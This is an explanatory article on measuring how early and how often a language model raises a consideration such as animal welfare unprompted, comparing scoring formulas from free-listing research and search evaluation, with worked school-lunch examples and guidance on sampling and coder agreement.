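# How early a language model raises a consideration, and what that shows about its values

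## What it means for a model to raise a consideration early

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its answer to an open question, such as how to plan a holiday or whether to take a job, brings up some reasons near the top and others further down, and leaves many out. A *consideration* is any reason or interest that an answer brings up, such as cost, safety, or the welfare of an animal. Some researchers treat the order of considerations as evidence about a model's values, much as one might draw conclusions from what a friend mentions first. But few studies have scored that order directly. Most of the evidence is about whether an answer mentions a consideration at all, what a model chooses when it has to act, or what happens inside the network while it processes text.

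Suppose a parent asks a model, "Can you plan a week of school lunches for my two kids?" The answer opens with protein and vegetables, warns about nut allergies, and suggests cooking in batches to save money. The parent sends the same question again and gets nearly the same plan, except that a line near the end recommends eggs from hens that live outdoors, because they suffer less. Animal welfare is *unprompted* here, meaning that the model raised it although the question neither named it nor asked for it.

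### Coding an answer

To compare such answers, someone has to turn them into lists. A coder, who may be a person or a second language model with written instructions, divides the answer into passages that each give a reason, labels each passage with a consideration, and numbers the labels by first appearance. If the answer comes back to cost in its last paragraph, cost keeps the number it already has. Five answers to the lunch question might come out like this:

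| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | nutrition | allergies | cost | |
| B | allergies | nutrition | cost | animal welfare |
| C | nutrition | cost | allergies | |
| D | nutrition | allergies | animal welfare | cost |
| E | nutrition | cost | allergies | |

Animal welfare appears in two answers out of five, a *mention rate* of 40 percent. Its *first rank*, the position at which it first appears, is 4 in answer B and 3 in answer D. Combining these figures into one score requires a rule for how much credit to give each position.

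Coding the answers for the table requires judgment. Suppose an answer recommends beans in place of beef and gives no reason. Beans are cheaper, arguably healthier, and don't require killing an animal, so the coder needs a rule for reasons that the answer only implies. The ranking also depends on how broad the categories are. If the coder merges nutrition and allergies into "health", cost moves from third place to second in answer A, even though the model hasn't changed.

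Nair and Wang (2025) used a version of this procedure in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* They had OpenAI's GPT-4o split answers to everyday moral dilemmas into separate arguments and label each with values from a list of 301. A value's position was that of the earliest argument carrying it. One argument can carry several values, which creates ties. For example, a passage about a friend who eats your food without asking received four labels, including personal autonomy and respect for property, so all four tie. The prompt also told the models to put the values they preferred most at the top, whereas the model in the lunch example was not told to rank anything.

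A fixed list also limits what a coder can find. *Position* (2026), a paper on tests of moral reasoning, makes the same complaint about the field at large, that a test covers only the features its designers anticipated. The alternative is to derive the labels from the answers, as Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did in *Values in the Wild* at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They ran a language model over 308,210 conversations that called for some interpretation and got 3,307 distinct labels for the values in Claude's answers. Human reviewers judged the labels accurate 98.8 percent of the time. The drawback of an open list is near-duplicates. The ten most common labels for *users'* values include both "clarity" and "clear communication", and anyone ranking them would first have to decide whether they are the same value.

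### Noticing, salience, weight and action

If the coding is sound and animal welfare does come third in answer D, a reader could take that to show any of four things.

The most modest reading of an early mention is that the model noticed the consideration, meaning that its processing of the question picked up a connection between lunches and animals. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) calls the moral version of this capacity "moral sensitivity", the ability to identify which facts of a case matter for a moral judgement. A mention is decent evidence that the model noticed, but silence is much weaker evidence that it didn't. *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MANTA, a test made up of five-turn conversations. The user begins with an everyday question that touches on an animal, then asks outright about its welfare, then pushes back three times.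 On a scale from 0 to 1, the seven models averaged 0.10 for raising the welfare of sardines unprompted, and about 0.40 for holding to their stated position under pressure afterwards. The two scores come from different rubrics, so the gap between them doesn't measure anything, but models that almost never brought up sardines still had some position to defend once the user did.

A stronger reading is that animal welfare came up readily. This readiness is called *salience*, a concept long used in research on people. *Benefit salience and consumers' selective attention to product features*, a study of shoppers, defines it as how readily people bring particular benefits to mind in relation to a kind of product. For models, a consideration is likewise salient relative to a question, so hens might come up quickly in answers about omelettes and hardly ever in answers about lunchboxes. Mention rate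 and first rank are both rough indicators of salience. In the table, nutrition appears in every answer and comes first in four out of five, so it is about as salient as a consideration can be.

A consideration's weight, by contrast, is how much it counts in what the answer recommends. Answer B could mention the hens and still put ham in three of the five lunches. Another answer could leave animals out and propose a vegetarian week because lentils are cheap. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) separates listing considerations from weighting them in a questionnaire for people. The questionnaire describes Emma, a product reviewer who has received a poor and possibly harmful gadget from a popular company and must decide whether to criticise it in public. Respondents type in the features of the situation that Emma should consider, divide 100 points among them by importance, give their reasons, and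 only then say what she should do. A respondent can type "her relationship with the company" in the top box and give it five points.

Psychologists took some time to respect this distinction in people. Miller and Peterson, in *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength*, report that social psychologists for many years treated accessibility (how easily an attitude comes to mind) and importance as interchangeable signs of one underlying strength. Consumer research had a similar muddle. Ittersum, Pennings and colleagues (2007), in *The Validity of Attribute-Importance Measurement*, reviewed the ten most common ways of measuring how much a product feature matters to people, found that the methods lacked validity, and argued that they measure different dimensions of importance. (Wansink, one of the co-authors, has had other papers retracted, so the review should not carry much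 alone.)

The strongest reading of answer D is that the model would act on animal welfare elsewhere. In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested action by giving ten models booking tools and requests that never mentioned animal welfare. They recorded what each model bought and ignored what it wrote. Picking at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, avoided it 64.7 percent of the time, and the other nine fell significantly below chance. When the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, described a travel company that cares about "the people, animals, and places" on a trip, the avoidance rate rose by 48 percentage points on average.

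Woodward, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) add in *Would your AI travel agent book a bullfight?*, a plain-language account of the same test, that these models can identify the welfare concerns about bullfighting when someone asks directly. However, the researchers wrote the harmful option to be the closest match to each request, so some of the shortfall may come from the models simply obeying the customer. The test still shows that a consideration can be available to a model and have little visible effect on its purchases.

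A *value*, in the working definition, is a stable tendency to give a consideration weight in judgements and choices across situations. No number of lunch plans can meet that standard, because they are all the same situation. Huang and colleagues use a looser definition, which counts any normative consideration that guides how a model reasons about or settles on a response, as judged from the response itself. The line about hens is enough to count by their definition. The looser definition suits a survey of conversations, but it leaves open whether the model gives the consideration weight across situations. In their data, for example, "healthy boundaries" turns up disproportionately when people ask for relationship advice. A count of mentions cannot show whether this is a stable value that few other questions touch or a habit of phrase that belongs to relationship advice.

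### How a model produces an answer

Part of the difficulty comes from the way these systems write. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, given the question and everything it has written so far. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. For an answer made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the probability of the whole is the product of the steps:

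$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid \text{question}, w_{<t})$$

where $w_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before the $t$-th.

The parent got two different plans because the model draws each next word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. Suppose that after the words "First, think about" it gives "nutrition" a probability of 0.6, "allergies" 0.3 and "cost" 0.1. Over a hundred runs of the same question, about sixty answers will start with nutrition and about ten with cost. An early draw also changes the odds of what follows, since each later word depends on the words before it. An answer that happens to start with cost may go on to bulk buying and never reach the hens. Finding out what a model tends to raise first therefore takes many answers. Nair and Wang drew ten long answers per question with the randomness setting ("temperature") at 0.9 and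 compared the resulting value orders. They found more agreement on everyday dilemmas than on social issues such as crime and technology.

Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to prewritten answers avoids the randomness of sampling. In *Assert, don't describe*, Brazilek and Dunn (2026) wrote pairs of answers, one favouring animals and one acknowledging the concern but concluding otherwise. They then averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in each answer to see which answer the model rated as more likely. Because both answers already mention animals, this method can measure a preference between conclusions but cannot show whether the model would have raised the subject itself.

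Many current models also write a *reasoning trace*, working text that they produce before the answer, in the same token-by-token way. A trace about school lunches might mention hens and label them irrelevant, and the answer might then leave them out. The order of considerations in the trace is therefore separate data from their order in the answer. Neither a trace nor a justification in the answer necessarily shows what produced the recommendation. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on moral competence and found none that investigated whether a model's justifications were the real grounds for its verdicts.

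A language model is a network of many simple units arranged in layers, and each unit outputs a number as the model processes a token. These numbers are the model's *activations*, and a researcher with access to the network can record them. The raw numbers are unintelligible to a person, so researchers often train a *probe*, a simple classifier that detects one piece of information in them. For example, a researcher could collect activations from texts that concern animal suffering and texts that do not, train a probe to separate them, and run it while the model processes the lunch question. A positive result would show that the information is present in the network. To find out whether the network uses that information, the researcher needs an *intervention*, which means changing the activations and checking whether the outcome changes.

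*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) is an example of such work. It edited the activations at a single token position in a single layer while models processed short lists of facts, and concluded that the models look up a fact by its place in the order of mention. The models retrieved the first fact most easily, as people tend to when they recall a list. This result concerns order in the question, which the user sets, and doesn't show what determines order in the answer.

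### Why anyone measures what nobody asked about

Users seldom ask a model whether it cares about animals, which is one reason not to rely on that question as a test, even though it would be simpler. Brazilek and Dunn assert, without measuring it, that people rarely ask about animal welfare directly and ask instead about recipes, pets and hunting. The opening questions in MANTA imitate this. In one, a dog owner with complaining neighbours asks whether citrus-spray bark collars are all the same or worth paying more for. The owner doesn't ask about the dog's welfare, so anything the model says about it is unprompted.

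Huang and colleagues found some support for this in real conversations. Users stated no values in 54.9 percent of the conversations they analysed, while Claude expressed none in only 1.4 percent. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the researchers counted implied values for Claude but only explicit ones for users. Even so, many people evidently ask for advice without saying what matters to them, and Claude's answers supply values that they left unstated.

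A direct question also supplies the consideration it is meant to detect. Pollsters have long known that this affects people's answers. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew Research Center asked voters which one issue had mattered most to their choice. When they were given five options that included the economy, 58 percent chose it, compared with 35 percent who named it when the question was open. Asking a model "Does animal welfare matter when you plan school lunches?" likewise gives it the consideration, and most existing tests of moral reasoning do something similar by presenting cases with the relevant features already picked out. *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, a test of how models reason about animals, tries to correct for this with a criterion called "Contextual Welfare Salience", which rewards an answer for mentioning large-scale harm to animals that the question left out.

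More mentions are not always better. Luong and colleagues give credit for bringing up welfare in reply to a question about procurement policy, but not for a lecture in reply to a question about seasoning chicken soup. They concede that where to draw the line is a normative choice. Reasonable parents, for example, could disagree about whether a lunch plan should mention the hens at all. *MoReBench* (2025), a broader test of moral reasoning, likewise instructs its rubric writers to reward answers that identify the key considerations without highlighting irrelevant ones. Human and automated scores for unprompted recognition in MANTA also agreed only partly, correlating at 0.61 in a check on 40 conversations with one model.

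Researchers who record the order in which a model raises considerations unprompted hold four main views on what it shows. One is that a model raises first what it treats as most important. Another is that order follows the question and the format, so a lunch plan opens with nutrition because that is how people write lunch plans. A third is that internal activity is better evidence, since a consideration may be active in the network but never appear in the text. The fourth is that no single measure is enough, because text, choices and activations each preserve only some features of the model's reasoning.

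## How order of mention is turned into a score

Suppose a model answers the school-lunch question ten times and raises five considerations in each answer. Animal welfare comes first in four answers and is absent from the other six, while cost comes third in all ten. A single score has to weigh how early a consideration appears against how often it appears. The formulas in common use weigh these differently, so some rank welfare higher and others rank cost higher.

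Almost all the formulas for scoring order of mention predate chatbots. Researchers who study vocabulary and culture built some for lists that people recite from memory, and researchers who evaluate search engines built others for pages of results. Only one comes from work on AI answers, and its purpose is to score websites. Each formula assumes how much weight to give the first item, so anyone who uses it adopts that assumption.

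Let $N$ be the number of answers, $F$ the number that mention a given consideration, $r$ the rank at which it first appears in an answer, and $L$ the number of considerations in that answer.

### Rate and rank kept apart

The two simplest measures need no weighting scheme:

$$\text{mention rate} = \frac{F}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{mean first rank} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{mentioned}} r_i$$

Animal welfare has a mention rate of 0.40 and a mean first rank of 1. Cost has a mention rate of 1.00 and a mean first rank of 3. The second formula averages only over the answers that mention the consideration, so something that came up first in one answer out of a thousand, and never otherwise, would have a perfect mean first rank. (Query theory, a psychological account of how people choose, uses a difference between median ranks instead.)

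*Two Indices Are Better than One* (Bimler and Uusküla, 2021) treats the two numbers as separate indicators of how prominent a word is among members of a culture, and suggests plotting one against the other as a complement to any combined index. This is a sensible default for model answers too, but a plot doesn't rank considerations, and someone comparing fifty of them across eight models will usually want one number.

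### Scores built for lists that people recite

In a *free-listing* study, a researcher asks people to name everything that comes to mind in some category, such as fruits or ways of staying healthy at school, and records the items in order. The standard score is Smith's S, which Smith published in 1993:

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{mentioned}} \frac{L_i - r_i + 1}{L_i}$$

An answer that leaves the item out adds nothing to the sum but still counts in $N$. *AnthroTools* (Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane, 2017), a paper on software for these studies, gives the example of a person who lists twenty things that "dog" brings to mind. "Labrador" in third place scores 18/20, or 0.9, and "purple" in last place scores 0.05. If only one person in ten names "purple", and names it last, its S is 0.005.

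In the lunch answers, welfare gets a full point four times, so its S is 0.40. Cost gets 3/5 of a point every time, so its S is higher, at 0.60. Each step down the list lowers the score by $1/L$ of a point, whether the step is from first to second or from fourth to fifth. This penalizes late mentions only mildly and favours considerations that come up reliably.

Free-listing researchers are not always clear about what the score measures. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane describe salience as accessibility "and/or importance". Keddem, Barg and Frasso call it a measure of an item's importance to respondents in their guide for health researchers, *Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* (2021). The formula uses only ranks and list lengths, so a score alone does not show importance. Whether early items are also important is a separate empirical question.

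The formula also has more than one published version. Keddem and colleagues print it without the "+1", as $(L - R)/L$, where $R$ is the item's rank. If ranks start at 1, the last item in every list, even a list of one, then scores zero, the same as an item that nobody mentioned. Welfare's score drops to 0.32 and cost's to 0.40. Their order stays the same here, but two teams could publish different figures for the same answers and call both "Smith's S".

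Sutrop, who studied colour terms in Estonian, proposed another index in 2001. It divides the mention rate by the mean position $mP$, which is the mean first rank under another name:

$$\text{Sutrop's index} = \frac{F}{N \times mP}$$

Welfare scores 4/(10 × 1) = 0.40 and cost scores 10/(10 × 3) = 0.33, so welfare now ranks higher. The score halves when the average position drops from first to second, a much heavier penalty than in Smith's S.

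Reversals like this can happen in real data. In *Beauty, elegance, grace, and sexiness compared*, German speakers wrote down what they associated with elegance. Of these, 27 people wrote "grace", at a mean rank of 2.89, and 43 wrote "aesthetics", at a mean rank of 5.09. Grace scores slightly higher on Sutrop's index, 0.062 to 0.056. The participants wrote 11.3 associations on average. If every list had been exactly that long, aesthetics would have scored higher on Smith's S, about 0.18 to 0.15.

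### Scores built for search results

Formulas for evaluating search engines give more credit for a useful page near the top of the ranked results. The same formulas can score how early a model raises a consideration if we treat the model's considerations as the ranked list and count the one of interest as relevant.

One of these formulas is *reciprocal rank*. *Direct Optimization of Ranking Measures* (2007) defines it as the inverse of the rank of the most relevant document, on the assumption that there is only one best document to find. Averaged over answers, with zero for an absence, it becomes

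$$\text{mean reciprocal rank} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{mentioned}} \frac{1}{r_i}$$

Welfare has a mean reciprocal rank of 0.40 and cost 0.33. These match their Sutrop indices only because each consideration always holds the same position when it appears. If welfare had come first in two answers and fifth in two others, its mean position would be 3 and its Sutrop index 0.13, while its mean reciprocal rank would be 0.24. Averaging reciprocals lets a few first places offset some very late ones, so the measure suits a researcher who thinks that coming first even occasionally is informative.

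Järvelin and Kekäläinen thought that division by rank was too harsh. They devised *discounted cumulative gain*, and *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) quotes their reasoning: the value of a document should fall with rank, "but not too steeply (e.g., as division by rank)", because some users persist down the page. They used a logarithm instead. In the form now common, the credit at rank $r$ is

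$$\frac{1}{\log_2(1 + r)}$$

which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.50 for third. Welfare scores 0.40 and cost 0.50, so cost is back in front.

An older form divides by $\log_2(r)$ from rank 2 onwards. Since $\log_2(2)$ is 1, it gives first and second place equal credit, so a consideration that always opens the answer ties with one that always comes second. *Mitigation Procedures to Rank Experts through Information Retrieval Measures* (2016) gives both forms and describes the newer one as a slight change that simplifies the formula, but the change isn't slight for order of mention, because it separates first place from second. *Learning the Gain Values and Discount Factors of DCG* (2012) calls the past choice of such discounts "rather arbitrary".

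*Rank-biased precision* makes the choice explicit. Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, proposed it, and *Recommender Systems* (2012), a review, describes the reader it has in mind. This reader always looks at the first item, then goes on to each next one with probability $p$ and otherwise stops. The chance of reaching rank $r$ is therefore $p^{r-1}$, and the credit at that rank is

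$$(1-p)\,p^{\,r-1}$$

where the factor $(1-p)$ makes the credits over an endless list add up to 1. Welfare scores $0.4(1-p)$ and cost scores $(1-p)p^2$. The two are equal when $p^2 = 0.4$, which is at $p \approx 0.63$. Below that value welfare wins, and above it cost does.

Such a reader looks at $1/(1-p)$ items on average, about 2.7 at the crossover. Researchers have used 0.5 for impatient readers and 0.8 or 0.95 for patient ones, so published values fall on both sides of the crossover. At 0.95 the reader would read twenty considerations on average, four times as many as the lunch answers contain. Park and Moffat (2008), in *Parameter Sensitivity in Rank-Biased Precision*, count having to choose $p$ as a drawback of the method. But the method at least makes the choice of steepness visible, whereas the logarithm and the reciprocal fix it in advance.

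All three are theories about readers. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* says that discounts exist to reflect how a user's perseverance wanes. That kind of theory suits questions about what users are likely to see in a model's answer, and someone could estimate $p$ by observing where people stop reading. But $p$ has no obvious meaning for questions about the model, which doesn't lose patience as it writes. The discount is then a stipulation about how much less a third-place mention shows than a first-place one. Smith's S does concern the maker of the list, but its equal steps are also a stipulation.

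### Counting words instead of items

The formula designed for AI answers comes from *generative engine optimization*, the practice of editing web pages so that AI search tools feature them more prominently. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023), in *GEO*, wanted to measure how visible one source is in an answer that cites several. A plain ranking wouldn't do, they argued, because such answers weave their sources together at different lengths and positions. Their first measure is the share of an answer's words that stand in sentences citing the source. The second shrinks each sentence's word count according to its place:

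$$\text{position-adjusted word count} = \frac{\sum_{s \in S_c} |s|\, e^{-\mathrm{pos}(s)/|S|}}{\sum_{s \in S_r} |s|}$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of words in sentence $s$, $S_c$ is the set of sentences that cite the source, and $S_r$ is the set of all sentences in the answer. To score a consideration, a coder would let $S_c$ be the set of sentences that raise it. If each lunch answer has five sentences of equal length, one for each consideration, and the exponent divides positions 1 to 5 by five, welfare averages 0.07 and cost averages 0.11.

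Word counts can reverse that result even when the order stays the same. Suppose that in the four answers about animals, the opening sentence takes up 40 of 100 words and the other four sentences take 15 each, while the remaining six answers don't change. Welfare then rises to 0.13 and cost falls to 0.10, which puts welfare ahead. This suits a researcher who treats length as a sign of emphasis, but it confuses a measure meant to capture only order, since a model may spend more words on a point because it needs more explaining.

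The exponent is also easy to misread. In the paper's notation, $S$ without a subscript is the set of retrieved sources (five per query in the experiments), but a reader could take it for the number of sentences. In an answer of twenty sentences, dividing by twenty gives each word in the last sentence 39 percent of the weight of a word in the first, while dividing by five gives it 2 percent. Aggarwal and colleagues justify the exponential shape by citing studies in which clicks on search results follow a power law. The simplest power law, $1/r$ (reciprocal rank), falls much faster over the first few places than their formula does.

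Later work still uses the measure. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) reports word count, position-weighted count, and a figure that combines them.

### Why the winner changes

In the lunch data, welfare comes first in four answers out of ten, so under any fixed scheme its score is 0.4 times the credit for first place. Cost comes third in all ten, so its score is the full credit for third place. Welfare therefore scores higher than cost exactly when the credit for third place is less than 40 percent of the credit for first.

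| Measure | Third place as a share of first | Animal welfare | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-biased precision, $p = 0.5$ | 0.25 | **0.20** | 0.13 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.33 | **0.40** | 0.33 |
| Sutrop's index | 0.33 | **0.40** | 0.33 |
| Logarithmic discount | 0.50 | 0.40 | **0.50** |
| Smith's S | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.60** |
| Rank-biased precision, $p = 0.8$ | 0.64 | 0.08 | **0.13** |
| Position-adjusted word count, equal sentences | 0.67 | 0.07 | **0.11** |

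Only comparisons within a row mean anything. Rank-biased precision gives welfare 0.20 in one row and 0.08 in another for the same ten answers.

The lunch answers alone can't show whether third place should count 33 percent or 60 percent as much as first. Researchers could fit the weights to an outside criterion, such as how often the model acts on the considerations it mentions first and third. Turning ranks into decision weights is a field of its own. Without an outside criterion, it is best to try several weighting schemes and check whether the finding holds.

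### Absences and list length

Every scheme in the table scores an absent consideration as zero. Mean first rank ignores absences, and the difference can be large. Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane illustrate their software with made-up lists of fruits from twenty people. Among the people who name it, peach has the highest average credit of the eight fruits, 0.875. But only two people name it, so its Smith's S is 0.0875, the lowest of the eight.

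A third option gives an absent consideration the rank just after the end of the list. In the lunch answers that is rank 6, so welfare's mean first rank is (4 × 1 + 6 × 6)/10 = 4.0, behind cost at 3.0.

Scoring an unmentioned consideration as zero is a reasonable default when the question is how readily it comes up, but this treats different kinds of omission alike. If the operator has told the model to be brief and it lists only five considerations, welfare might have come sixth in a longer answer. We know only that it ranks below fifth, which statisticians call a *censored* observation. A refusal ranks nothing, so counting it as an absence lowers every consideration's score. It makes more sense to report refusals separately.

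Smith's S depends on list length. If the model listed ten considerations per answer instead of five, and cost stayed third, the S for cost would rise from 0.60 to 0.80. Welfare, still first in four answers, would stay at 0.40. Cost can therefore appear more salient just because the model added five items below it. The reciprocal, logarithmic and rank-biased scores don't change in this case, because they depend only on distance from the top.

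Free-listing researchers have tried to correct for list length. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* rescales the scores of each of its 399 respondents to add up to one, so that people who listed many foods don't count for more. But first place is then worth 1 in a list of one, 0.33 in a list of five and 0.18 in a list of ten, so the top items in short answers count for more in the average. *An Improved Measure of Cognitive Salience in Free Listing Tasks* (Robbins, Nolan and Chen, 2017) offers another index of position and frequency, scaled from 0 to 1 to allow comparison between lists of any length. For model answers, it is simpler to ask for a fixed number of considerations, though the answers are then not quite what the model would otherwise have written.

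### Ties, repeats and opening lines

A sentence often gives several reasons. "Outdoor eggs cost more, but the hens that lay them suffer less" raises cost and then animal welfare. The coder can rank them by word order, give both the better rank, or give both the average of the two ranks. Nair and Wang's method produces many such ties.

Suppose that allergy and cost share a passage in all ten lunch answers, in second and third place. Ranking them by word order puts cost third, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.33, behind welfare. Giving both the average rank of 2.5 raises cost to 0.40, level with welfare. Giving both the better rank raises it to 0.50, ahead of welfare. When counting words, Aggarwal and colleagues split the words of a shared sentence equally among the sources it cites, so each reason in the twelve-word sentence about eggs would get six words. Most of the twelve words concern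 the hens, but an equal split leaves no room for the coder's preferences.

Scoring also requires a rule for items that a person mentions more than once. In the fruit data, one person lists "apple" both first and second in a list of three. The AnthroTools software can keep the earliest mention (a credit of 1), average the two (0.83) or add them (1.67), but it raises an error when a sum exceeds 1. Keeping the earliest mention matches the definition of first rank. Repeats also appear when a coder merges categories. For example, if "price" is second and "budget" is fifth, merging them into "cost" produces two mentions of cost.

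Many models also open with a pleasantry that restates the request, such as "Healthy, affordable lunches are easier than you think!" A coder who takes that line literally would rank nutrition first and cost second, before the advice has begun. If all ten lunch answers opened with this line, cost's mean reciprocal rank would rise to 0.50. Welfare would fall to third place in the four answers where it had come first, and its mean reciprocal rank would fall to 0.13.

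Deleting such openings is defensible if the coder sets the rule before seeing any results. The rule might be to start the count at the first sentence that recommends something. Opening summaries are harder to handle because an answer that begins with a bulleted list of "key points" and then expands on them in another order contains two rankings, and the coder has to choose one. Scoring the answers both with and without their openings shows how much the openings affect the scores.

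### How many answers are enough

Ten answers are few. For a mention rate $\hat p$ from $n$ independent answers, the Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the rate the model would show over very many answers:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence. Four mentions in ten give an interval from about 0.17 to 0.69. Forty in a hundred give 0.31 to 0.50.

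In the lunch data, welfare's mean reciprocal rank and Smith's S both equal its mention rate, 0.40, because it comes first whenever it is mentioned. The interval around that rate, 0.17 to 0.69, includes cost's scores on both measures, 0.33 and 0.60, so ten answers don't show which consideration scores higher on either measure. If the rates held steady and cost always came third, separating 0.40 from 0.33 would take about 200 answers.

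Scores that depend on rank as well as presence need a more general method. In *Modeling Uncertainty around Free-list Cultural Salience Scores*, Major-Smith and Purzycki observe that most free-list studies informally compare single scores, and they demonstrate ways to estimate the uncertainty in those scores. One is the *bootstrap*, in which the researcher draws ten answers at random from the ten collected, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After a few thousand rounds, the range of the middle 95 percent of the recalculated scores is used as the uncertainty interval.

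The bootstrap only resamples the answers already collected. Cost came third in all ten, so every round returns 0.60 and the interval has no width, even though the model might place cost elsewhere in another answer. A consideration that never appeared scores exactly zero in every round, so its interval has no width either. The other approach is a Bayesian regression. Major-Smith and Purzycki provide software for one that can treat zeros (absences) and ones (first places) separately from the scores in between. It can allow for outcomes missing from the sample, but the width of its interval depends partly on the prior assumptions.

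Neither method helps if all the answers come from one question. A thousand answers about planning lunch can give a very precise score for lunch plans but no information about dinner parties. Even the wording of a question may matter. In *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 30 queries and reworded versions of them to seven OpenAI and Gemini models and compared which web domains the answers cited. With the Gemini models, rewording changed the set of cited domains for every query. Considerations may well be steadier, because the choice of sources also depends on a search step. For audits of such systems, Wen and colleagues recommend bootstrapping by query. For considerations, that means drawing whole questions at random, with all their answers, so that the interval reflects how much the score varies between questions.

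### Errors in the coding

Sampling intervals take the coded lists as correct. To check that, two people can code the same answers independently, and the usual statistic for their agreement is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which they agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The correction matters most for rare considerations. Suppose two coders each find animal welfare in 10 percent of passages and agree on 90 percent of all passages. By chance alone they would agree on 82 percent, so kappa is only 0.44, and each coder confirms just half of the other's finds.

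*Witchcraft, Envy, and Norm Enforcement in Mauritius*, which scored free lists with Smith's S, is a good example of how to code them. Two coders who did not know which experimental condition each list came from reached a kappa of 0.75 (interval 0.56 to 0.94), and the first author settled their disagreements. Keddem and colleagues recommend merging synonyms in rounds, starting with forms of the same word and only later grouping similar concepts. They describe one team in which a third researcher reviewed the categories that two others had agreed on. For model answers, blind coding means hiding which model wrote the text.

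Kappa calculated on the labels doesn't measure whether coders agree on the ranks. Two coders could agree on every consideration an answer raises and still number them differently if only one of them counted the opening line. The direct check is to calculate the final score from each coder's lists and compare the two.

A language model can code large numbers of answers, but its errors can be systematic. A model that misclassifies "free-range" as a point about taste may do so in every answer, and collecting more answers won't average that out. False positives distort the results most when the true rate is low. For example, if a coder correctly flags 90 percent of the answers that mention animal welfare and wrongly flags 5 percent of those that don't, it will flag 39 percent of answers when the true rate is 40 percent, but 6.7 percent when the true rate is 2 percent, which is more than three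 times the true rate.

A researcher who knows the program's error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the reported rate and dividing by the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, which gives (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 0.02. To estimate those rates, people must code a random subset from scratch. Asking them to approve the program's labels, as Huang and colleagues' reviewers did for values in Claude's conversations, can show that the labels are accurate but won't uncover considerations the program missed. A false positive also pushes every later consideration down a place, so one at the top moves cost from third to fourth and lowers its reciprocal rank from 0.33 to 0.25.

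### What to report with a score

A figure quoted without its formula can be misread. Aggarwal and colleagues reported that their edits could raise a source's visibility in AI answers "by up to 40%". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the work that followed, rejects the general claim that such editing raises visibility by 40 percent, because the figure is the largest relative gain on one metric in one configuration.

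An adequate report on the lunch data would read roughly as follows. The researchers sampled ten answers to one question, which they print in full. They used a named version of the model at a stated temperature and didn't tell it to rank anything. They skipped opening lines that only restated the request, ranked considerations by first mention, broke ties by which word came first, and gave a consideration zero for any answer that didn't mention it. Animal welfare had a mention rate of 0.40 (interval 0.17 to 0.69) and a mean first rank of 1. Cost had a mention rate of 1.00 (0.72 to 1.00) and a mean first rank of 3. Smith's S, in the version with "+1", was higher for cost, while mean reciprocal rank was higher for welfare. Two coders made the lists without knowing which model had written the answers, and the report gives their kappa and the scores from each coder's lists.

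If a language model did the coding, the report should also include the model's instructions and its error rates on a hand-coded subset. A study with many questions should state whether the intervals come from resampling answers or questions. The coded lists should be public so that readers can apply a different weighting scheme in a few minutes.

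## The case that what comes first matters most

Four of the five lunch plans coded earlier mention nutrition first, so a reader could easily conclude that the model cares more about nutrition than about cost. The best argument for that conclusion has two parts. The first is that what matters to someone comes to mind easily, so an early mention is a sign of importance. The second is that what comes to mind early shapes the rest of the deliberation, so an early mention also influences the decision. Nearly all the evidence comes from people, and it supports the second part much better than the first.

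### Common items tend to come early

Free listing supplies the oldest evidence. In 1950 the psychologists Bousfield and Barclay reported that when people listed the members of a category, the words that turned up in the most lists also tended to stand near the top. A small calculation shows why this should happen. Suppose that nutrition, allergies and cost come to mind with strengths of 6, 3 and 1. A person names two of them, picking each time among those that are left, with probabilities proportional to strength. Over many such lists, the results would be:

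| Consideration | Strength | Share of lists | Mean first rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | 6 | 92% | 1.35 |
| Allergies | 3 | 78% | 1.62 |
| Cost | 1 | 29% | 1.66 |

Mention rate and first rank both follow from the same strengths, which is a good reason to treat them as two indicators of salience. The example also shows that mean first rank can be insensitive to differences in strength when lists are short. Allergies is three times as strong as cost, but their mean ranks differ by only 0.04.

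In real lists, items that more people mention tend to come earlier, but not always. In the German study of elegance, for example, more people wrote "aesthetics" than "grace", but "grace" came earlier on average.

Participants in a free-listing study don't have to make any decisions. Someone who lists "apple" first when naming fruits has shown that apples come to mind readily, but might still prefer mangoes.

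### Query theory

Johnson, Häubl and Keinan (2007) used the order of people's thoughts to explain the *endowment effect*, in which people who own something, such as a mug, usually ask more for it than non-owners would give up to get it. According to their *query theory*, owners and non-owners search their memories with the same questions, but in a different order. Owners think first of reasons to keep the mug and then of uses for the money, while non-owners do the reverse.

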